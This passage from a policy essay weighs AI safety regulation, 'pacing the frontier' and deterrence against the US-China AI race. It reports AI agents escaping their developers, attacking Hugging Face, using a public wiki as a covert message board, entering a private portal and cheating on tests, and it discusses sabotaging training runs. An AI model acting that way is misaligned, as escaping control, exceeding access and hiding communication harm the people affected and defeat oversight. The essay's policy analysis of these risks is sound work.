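Keeping a model private does much less to prevent loss of control. The essay *America First* points out that companies can release new abilities more slowly without slowing their own research much. That should reassure someone who mainly wants to preserve the American lead, but a model can escape its developers before it is released, as one did at OpenAI.

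### Whether safety rules would lose the race

In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the best-known attempt to calculate how far safety rules would set America back in the race. He looked at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly required the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

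Alexander guessed that OpenAI would spend about $25 million on such tests and between $25 billion and $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1%. He expected campaigners to ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location, which might add another 1%. America had ten times as much compute as China. If that let it train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

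Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. On that basis, a 2% rise in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. The actual lead in released models is only three to eight months, so compute seems to add less time than he assumed, but losing a few days would hardly matter even with a three-month lead.

His estimate of the cost is shakier. Alexander considers the possibility that a rule really adds 10% to the cost of training, and that there will eventually be ten such rules. Together they would make training about 2.6 times as expensive and, by the same conversion, cause a delay of five to ten months, which is about as long as the whole lead. He replies that selling China advanced chips would do far more damage, and he's puzzled that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support those sales. His complaint about their inconsistency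 is fair, but a ten-month delay would still be large.

A larger problem is that the estimate treats delay as a financial cost. America can make up for a 2% rise in costs by buying more chips, but no amount of spending can shorten a 60-day wait required by law. Such a wait matters less if it delays only the sale of a finished model, because researchers can start on the next one during the tests. It matters more if the company can't use the model for research until the tests are over, because that slows the research too.

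So Alexander is right about the rules he was discussing, but his figure doesn't cover the ones people proposed in 2026. By June, Amodei wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for qualified outsiders to test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed. Such a system might cause delays of days or months, depending on how quickly the testers worked. Alexander himself expected that stronger rules might one day slow America enough to make the Chinese threat a relevant objection.

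Some rules could help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and security that keeps an AI from escaping a data centre also helps keep out Chinese spies. Rules about how ordinary businesses use AI might hurt America's position more. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law that made schools, hospitals and employers assess their AI systems for discrimination every year and let people appeal against decisions. China hopes to win by using AI widely, so someone who wants to beat it should probably worry more about laws like Colorado's than about safety tests at OpenAI.

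Careless development can also be slow. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a private Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might therefore lose no time overall. This is possible, but better monitoring might have prevented many of these accidents without a slowdown.

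### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

By September, Amodei thought that testing alone was no longer enough. His essay gives the speed of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face as its reasons for slowing down.

The attack did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how he reached those numbers, so they are best read as an informed guess by someone with a commercial interest in AI. He also admits that similar but less serious incidents have happened at Anthropic.

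Amodei proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked.
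3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei's condition for the second step is that democracies slow down by no more than their lead. Otherwise, according to Bauschard's summary of Amodei's warning, projects associated with the CCP could pull ahead.

Many people inside the companies already wanted something similar. In July, after the attack, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have now signed a petition asking for the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear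 chain reaction.

### How much slowing the lead allows

How much Amodei's condition permits depends on the length of America's lead. In the simplest case, China keeps its present pace and America uses up its whole lead. A useful yardstick is Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much better model to build the next one. Lifland and his colleagues expect this wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months.

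| American lead | How long America could go at half speed | What the lead would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | The delay to automated research, but not the longer delay to automated white-collar work |
| 6 months | 1 year | Both delays, with at least a month to spare |
| 2 years | 4 years | The extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work |

If America led by three months, Amodei's waiting period could therefore let China reach the later milestone first. With a six-month lead, it could complete the wait and stay ahead, but it would lose that lead if it took the extra year that he thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

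The simple case is too pessimistic in one way, because Chinese companies that copy American models would probably slow down too. *America First* also makes this argument, but admits it is speculation. In Gan's model, this slowdown doubles the time available.

It is also too optimistic because someone has to measure the lead first, and the estimate could be wrong. In April Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind. If America relied on that estimate and slowed by seven months, but the true lead was three, China would end up four months ahead. A sensible government would keep some of the lead in reserve, which leaves even less time for safety work. The reserve would have to be larger if recursive self-improvement made each month of the lead more valuable.

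Parrack thinks the American lead shouldn't be measured in months. America has about nine times as much compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra experiments speed up research less than proportionally, Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. America could then let China catch up somewhat, match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips, and use the rest for safety and for running AI in the economy and the armed forces.

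This is a good reason not to panic if the lead in models shrinks. But it relies on Chinese developers staying divided, which Parrack acknowledges as a possible objection. If Beijing pooled its companies' compute, each of five American companies might have only about 1.4 times as much as the single Chinese project. Parrack's estimate of relative speed is close to the square root of the advantage in compute, and by that rule each American company would be only about 1.2 times as fast. America would still have far more chips for running AI, but nine times as many AI workers might not help much if China's were a generation better.

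### Objections from both sides

Elliot Leavy objects that Amodei's plan threatens both ways of winning the race: owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and reaching superintelligence first. Amodei wants it to be possible to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy fears that poorer countries will come to depend on Chinese AI.

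The conflict with open-weight models is real, but the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the frontier, so a rule covering only the most capable models might not affect it yet. On superintelligence, Leavy's objection would be decisive if America planned to slow down by more than its lead. Amodei's condition rules that out if governments measure the lead correctly and stick to the condition.

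The Institute for Progress, the think tank that opposes selling H200s to China, is less hostile to pacing. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns against slowing down lightly because more advanced AI could bring large economic benefits. But it supports some preparation now, partly because it expects a public backlash to produce badly reasoned laws such as broad bans on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. A moratorium would reduce America's advantage in compute whether or not it made models safer, so people who put the race first also have reason to want more careful rules in place before any backlash.

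Dave Karpf criticises the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are enormous. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as Anthropic's staff, they would hardly be independent, and if they earned a fifth as much, many would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron while Enron was paying it.

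Evaluators can still be useful without being fully independent. Without METR's investigators, the public would know a good deal less about the Hugging Face attack. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and it will be most inconvenient when a rival is about to overtake the company. A law requiring the government to choose and pay the evaluators would address much of Karpf's objection.

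### The November sequel

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, moves in that direction by outlining a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and wider powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

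The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, which a government agency could lengthen. Amodei doesn't want to ban recursive self-improvement outright, because AI companies have used models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data. He fears a model that builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involved. The wait would give people time to examine each new model without restricting ordinary uses.

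Lifland supports most of this but would prefer to cap the compute companies use for AI research. Amodei also wants the government to block models that reach certain abilities before safety has caught up. Lifland thinks officials would inevitably have to make contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A cap on compute would avoid some of those disputes. The type of slowdown also matters a lot. His group estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

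Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more doubtful about Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry, since rivals copy whatever attracts talented staff. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race by racing ahead itself, and that its standards are still "woefully inadequate". The two effects are hard to separate, and Anthropic profits from leading whichever is larger.

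They agree about China and liability, however. Amodei answers the fear of China by arguing that America has other ways to hold it back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Anthropic would itself be subject to the state laws and the liability, which makes these two positions more credible than proposals that would mainly burden its competitors.

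### What Washington has done

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that pacing AI development requires companies to agree on a safe pace and find a way to check that everyone keeps to it. The government then has to remove legal barriers and bind companies that refuse. He and Scott Singer wrote in mid-September that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time (Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The president might even use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

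The administration had taken some steps to address the dangers. An executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and called for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House also wrote a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it confidential. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish it. There may be good reasons to keep the details of hacking tests secret, but without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether it would stop a dangerous model or merely give the government early access to it.

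On 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing Amodei's proposal, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House with six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the accord left room for later legislation, but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

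The accord shows that some safety measures are possible in Trump's Washington despite the fear of China. But this one was about the easiest to accept, because audits needn't shrink the American lead if companies can pass them and still develop AI as fast as before. Karpf's objection to voluntary evaluators also applies to auditors that the companies hire themselves.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

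The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

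The White House's framework for legislation, by contrast, would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the three to what Amodei wants, and its evaluators would work for the government, as Karpf would presumably prefer. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028, and Amodei's botnet warning covers the period up to September 2027. Anyone who believes his timetable should want at least the waiting period to start much sooner.

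### What Americans want

American voters seem much less worried about losing the race than their politicians, although the answers depend on the wording. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China, so it's unlikely that anyone designed the question to favour safety. But the question didn't mention China, and some people may have chosen the rules because they care about data security, not because they worry about superintelligence.

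In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option was also described as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which probably raised its support.

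On a harder question in the same poll, half of the voters wanted America to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a very powerful AI. Only 23% wanted America to build such an AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. That is still a clear preference for safety, but a smaller one, and the first option rests on the assumption that America could make other countries obey its restrictions.

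Both polls predate Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made people more cautious about AI or more afraid of China getting it. Neither measured how many months of the American lead people would give up for safer AI, or whether they would still want to slow down if China didn't.

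## Whether an American lead makes agreement or war more likely

Anthropic thinks Beijing will be more willing to cooperate on AI safety if America is far ahead. Some critics of racing think Beijing might attack instead. China's leaders have never faced this situation, so most of the evidence for either prediction is indirect. The closest thing to a test is the three talks about AI that the two governments held in 2026.

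### How a lead could help in negotiations

Anthropic writes in its *2028* paper that the prospects for productive talks on AI safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the paper's good scenario, the lead also deters aggression. Bessent similarly says that China is willing to discuss AI because America is ahead.

A comfortable American lead could make agreement more likely, because China would have more to gain from ending a race it expected to lose, and the United States could slow down or share some of what it has without falling behind.

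But the leading country also has less reason to stop. And if the deal is a freeze, the follower has to accept second place, which was one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan. Countries sometimes accept second place for a while. In 1922 Japan signed a treaty that limited it to three-fifths of America's battleship tonnage, but it left the treaty 14 years later.

The talks of 2026 don't settle whether an American lead makes agreement more likely, because each side thinks the other came to them out of weakness. Bessent credits the American lead for the talks. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. A simpler explanation is that both governments had just seen what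 AI agents could do to other people's computers and wanted to protect their own.

### Why a lead could look like a closing window

Bauschard objects that an American lead large enough to reassure Washington could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

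What political scientists call a commitment problem could lead China to start a fight it could avoid by making a deal. In a simple example, the two countries are dividing something worth 100, and today's balance of power gives each 50. China expects to be left with 10 once America has superintelligence. If China attacks now, it preserves the balance, but each side loses 15 and ends up with 35.

America could promise China 40 for ever in return for peace. Both countries would be better off than if they fought, since China would get 40 and America 60, instead of 35 each. But once America had superintelligence, China couldn't stop it from cutting the 40 to 10. A Chinese leader who foresaw this would attack even if the American president was sincere, because a later president could break the promise.

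This conclusion depends on the numbers, though. If China lost 45 by attacking, it would be left with 5 and would do better to accept the 10. China would also be less tempted to attack if it thought that superintelligence was decades away, or that a lead in AI would never become decisive.

The more convinced supporters of an American race are that superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, the more they should expect China to try to stop America from getting it. Those who think a lead in AI is worth about as much as a lead in jet engines can expect China to react much as it did to American jet engines.

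Leaders who talk about preventive attacks often decide against them, which is some reason to think an American lead in AI wouldn't start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. But a few Chinese bombs could not have let Mao dominate America. Beijing would have more to fear than Washington did if it believed what Aschenbrenner says about superintelligence.

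The danger seems most concrete in Taiwan, because TSMC's factories there make the best American AI chips. A blockade or invasion would set American AI back by years without an attack on American soil. It would hurt Chinese companies less, since the law already bars them from buying most of those chips. But China would be risking war with a nuclear power. It has also wanted Taiwan for its own reasons since long before anyone worried about AGI, so an American lead might affect when Beijing acts more than whether it does.

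For now, Beijing isn't behaving as if it were running out of time to act, or it would have let in more H200 chips. That could change if Chinese leaders believed what American officials say in public. Bessent warns that nothing else would matter if China won, and people in Beijing can conclude the same about an American win.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They accept that rivals would attack a country on the verge of dominance, but think the threat of attack could keep the peace.

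Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether or not its developers can control it. If the developers lose control, everyone is in danger, and if they keep it, their government can dominate everyone else. So any country that bids for dominance should expect others to sabotage it, which should deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

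The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or bribed insiders could then secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performed poorly for no apparent reason. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think burying data centres deep underground to protect them would be impractical, because each would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and the total cost would rise to hundreds of billions of dollars.

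To keep this standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. It also argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites would spot it and China would act before it was finished.

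*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, sets out what this kind of deterrence needs. Red lines must be clear, and others must be able to monitor them. The country making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the country receiving it must weigh the costs as expected. The agenda leaves open whether governments could develop the methods fast enough, whether they could sabotage a project repeatedly, and whether leaders would carry out the threat.

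The red line is already a problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, rather than AI that helps human researchers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software. Human engineers were still in charge, so this didn't cross the line. But if the figure rises to 99% and the engineers mostly watch, foreign spies will struggle to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

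The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. A country can wait until missiles are in the air before it retaliates, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, relying on intelligence that may be wrong. Had the United States resorted to sabotage in 1960, it would have been responding to a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. And a threat to strike data centres with missiles is hard to believe, because a president who lost one in Texas to a Chinese missile would be under enormous pressure to hit back.

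Hacking is a more believable threat, but it favours the side that is better at it. American models are ahead at hacking, so America might be able to spoil Chinese training runs while protecting its own. Deterrence wouldn't then be mutual, and Beijing might conclude that only the more violent options would work. China would also have to sabotage several American companies at once, each with data centres in many places, because sabotaging only one company would mostly help its competitors.

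MAIM is more convincing as a warning against seeking dominance than as a plan for keeping the peace. Covert sabotage might well delay a project by some months, and a government considering a bid for dominance should expect someone to try it. But peace doesn't seem stable if it depends on each side correctly guessing how advanced the other's secret research is.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

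Trump visited Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). They signed nothing on AI at that meeting (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify, or what each side would tell the other. For example, it's unclear whether Beijing would have used the channel if Chinese AI agents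 had done to a Chinese website what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face.

The two governments' statements use different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese State Council's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, is almost identical but says "AI" throughout. The wording hardly matters in itself, but if the two accounts differ on something this simple, the governments could easily disagree about what counts as an incident.

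Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese account of their meeting promises more cooperation on AI but gives little detail, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

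Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI makes military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

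A written version of the new agreement would help, because Bessent described it in two different ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and also that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". Both armies are working on drones that pick their own targets, which would break the first rule but probably not the second.

None of these agreements limits how powerful AI may become or how fast, but they are still worth having. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and that mistake is about the most plausible way for AI to cause an accidental war. The agreements also don't weaken either country's position in the race, which is probably why the two governments could agree on them.

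### How Chinese experts see American calls to slow down

When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked several Chinese experts for their views, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the slowdown a story told to protect the interests of capital. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy on international trade, said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they themselves would do to others.

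A state newspaper chose these three people to quote, and none of them is an AI safety researcher. The article also treats American officials' refusal to slow down as part of the same plan to contain China, so it is hard to see what an American could propose that wouldn't count as containment.

But the experts are right that Amodei's plan would keep America ahead. The essay that started the argument says pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and it also asks for tighter chip controls. Chinese readers can reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to preserve that lead. Amodei is probably sincere about the danger too, but that doesn't make his terms any more attractive to Beijing.

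The Fudan University analysis is more careful, and mainly suggests that Anthropic's call for a way to pause AI development may have been financially motivated. It notes that Anthropic made the call on 4 June, three days after filing confidentially to go public, and released two more powerful models on 9 June. American critics such as Karpf have said much the same.

There is suspicion on the American side too. Gordon Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that China has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to reduce the American lead. So each side suspects the other of talking about safety in order to win the race. A proposal is therefore more believable if it requires the side making it to give something up, and neither government has yet made one that does.

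### What an agreement to slow down would have to check

Anthropic's June report, which Goldstein quotes, says that a real pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. It calls this much harder than nuclear arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

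Some parts of the job are much easier than others:

| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | Whether this can be done now |
|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centres | Satellite pictures and electricity use | Yes, for the largest sites |
| The number of chips each country has | Factory and sales records, and chips that report their location | Partly |
| What a data centre is doing with its chips | Inspectors on site, or tools that record the work without revealing secrets | Only with a lot of trust in the inspectors |
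| AI doing research on its own successors | Outside evaluators inside companies | Only where a company lets them in |
| New ideas that make training cheaper | Spies and whistleblowers | Not reliably |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 120,000 American homes. A government could spread the same chips over many smaller sites, but this would make training slower and more difficult.

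Counting chips is harder. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought into China is so uncertain that the difference between its low and high ends could supply several frontier training projects. An inspector would need a far more precise count, and would also need to know how many chips Huawei makes.

Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code running in a data centre and report only whether it broke the rules, so that neither country learned the other's secrets. They call the idea speculative. Each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector and that the inspector would report truthfully, and AI systems have cheated on tests in 2026.

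The evaluators that Amodei wants inside companies could check some of this, and he says Anthropic has begun working with some. But they aren't accountable to the Chinese government, and it is hard to imagine the US government admitting Chinese evaluators. According to the Fudan analysis, the Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to run AI from eight American technology companies on its classified networks, so some of the most advanced work is moving to places that even American outsiders can't inspect.

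Limiting only what is easy to see could avoid these difficulties. A post on the blog Continuations proposes a coarse agreement between America and China on new computing capacity, because recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding huge amounts of it. Inspectors could check such a limit mostly from space. But China would resist a total freeze because it would preserve America's sevenfold advantage in compute, and America would never accept losing that advantage under equal limits. The negotiators would have to settle on a ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922. A freeze on construction also wouldn't stop developers from using better methods to get more out of the chips they already have.

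An American lead could let America accept fairly loose inspections under an agreement to stop AI development, but China would need stricter ones. Suppose America is six months ahead, both countries agree to stop, and cheating takes four months to detect. If China secretly continues at its normal speed, it will still be two months behind when America finds out. If America does the same, it will be ten months ahead when China finds out. A longer lead therefore makes the same deal safer for America and riskier for China. Anthropic mostly leaves the added risk to China out of its argument about leverage.

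### Whether export controls help or get in the way

The talks in Shenzhen suggest that export controls don't stop the two governments from talking. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on rented chips, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump at the airport with a hug, a welcome that broke nearly five decades of precedent. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and should "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. Her advice suggests that the controls give the United States leverage.

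But a threat or sanction gives a country leverage only if the other side believes that concessions would end it. Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and Bessent says Trump has taken a very firm line on chips. If America won't relax the controls whatever China does, they may preserve the American lead, but Washington can't use them to bargain for an agreement. There is no public sign that it has offered to ease them in exchange for limits on AI development.

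Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, thinks tighter controls would do harm by undermining cooperation with China on safety. He argues that Anthropic can't ignore this if it really wants such cooperation, especially if chips become a useful way to verify an agreement. The United States could ask Nvidia to build verification tools into the chips it sells, but it can't do the same with Huawei's, so the more Chinese developers rely on Huawei, the more Beijing's help will be needed to verify any agreement. Ding grants that the controls might still be justified despite this harm.

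The opposite effect may be larger for the next few years. With fewer chips, China would have less compute to use for cheating on an agreement, and a hidden project would take up a larger share of it. If McGuire is right about how few good chips Huawei can make, most of China's compute will come from American-designed chips for some time anyway. Ding's objection gets stronger the longer the race lasts, though.

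Access to chipmaking tools would be America's strongest offer, but also the hardest to take back if China broke the deal. America could reduce that risk by easing export controls on the tools in steps, taking each step only after inspections. China would want protection too, since America could stop servicing the machines once China had slowed down.

The commitment problem is a reason to negotiate early. A country's promise not to abuse an advantage is easier to believe while the other side can still respond if the promise is broken, so the large lead that Anthropic wants to negotiate from could leave Beijing with the least reason to trust any resulting agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
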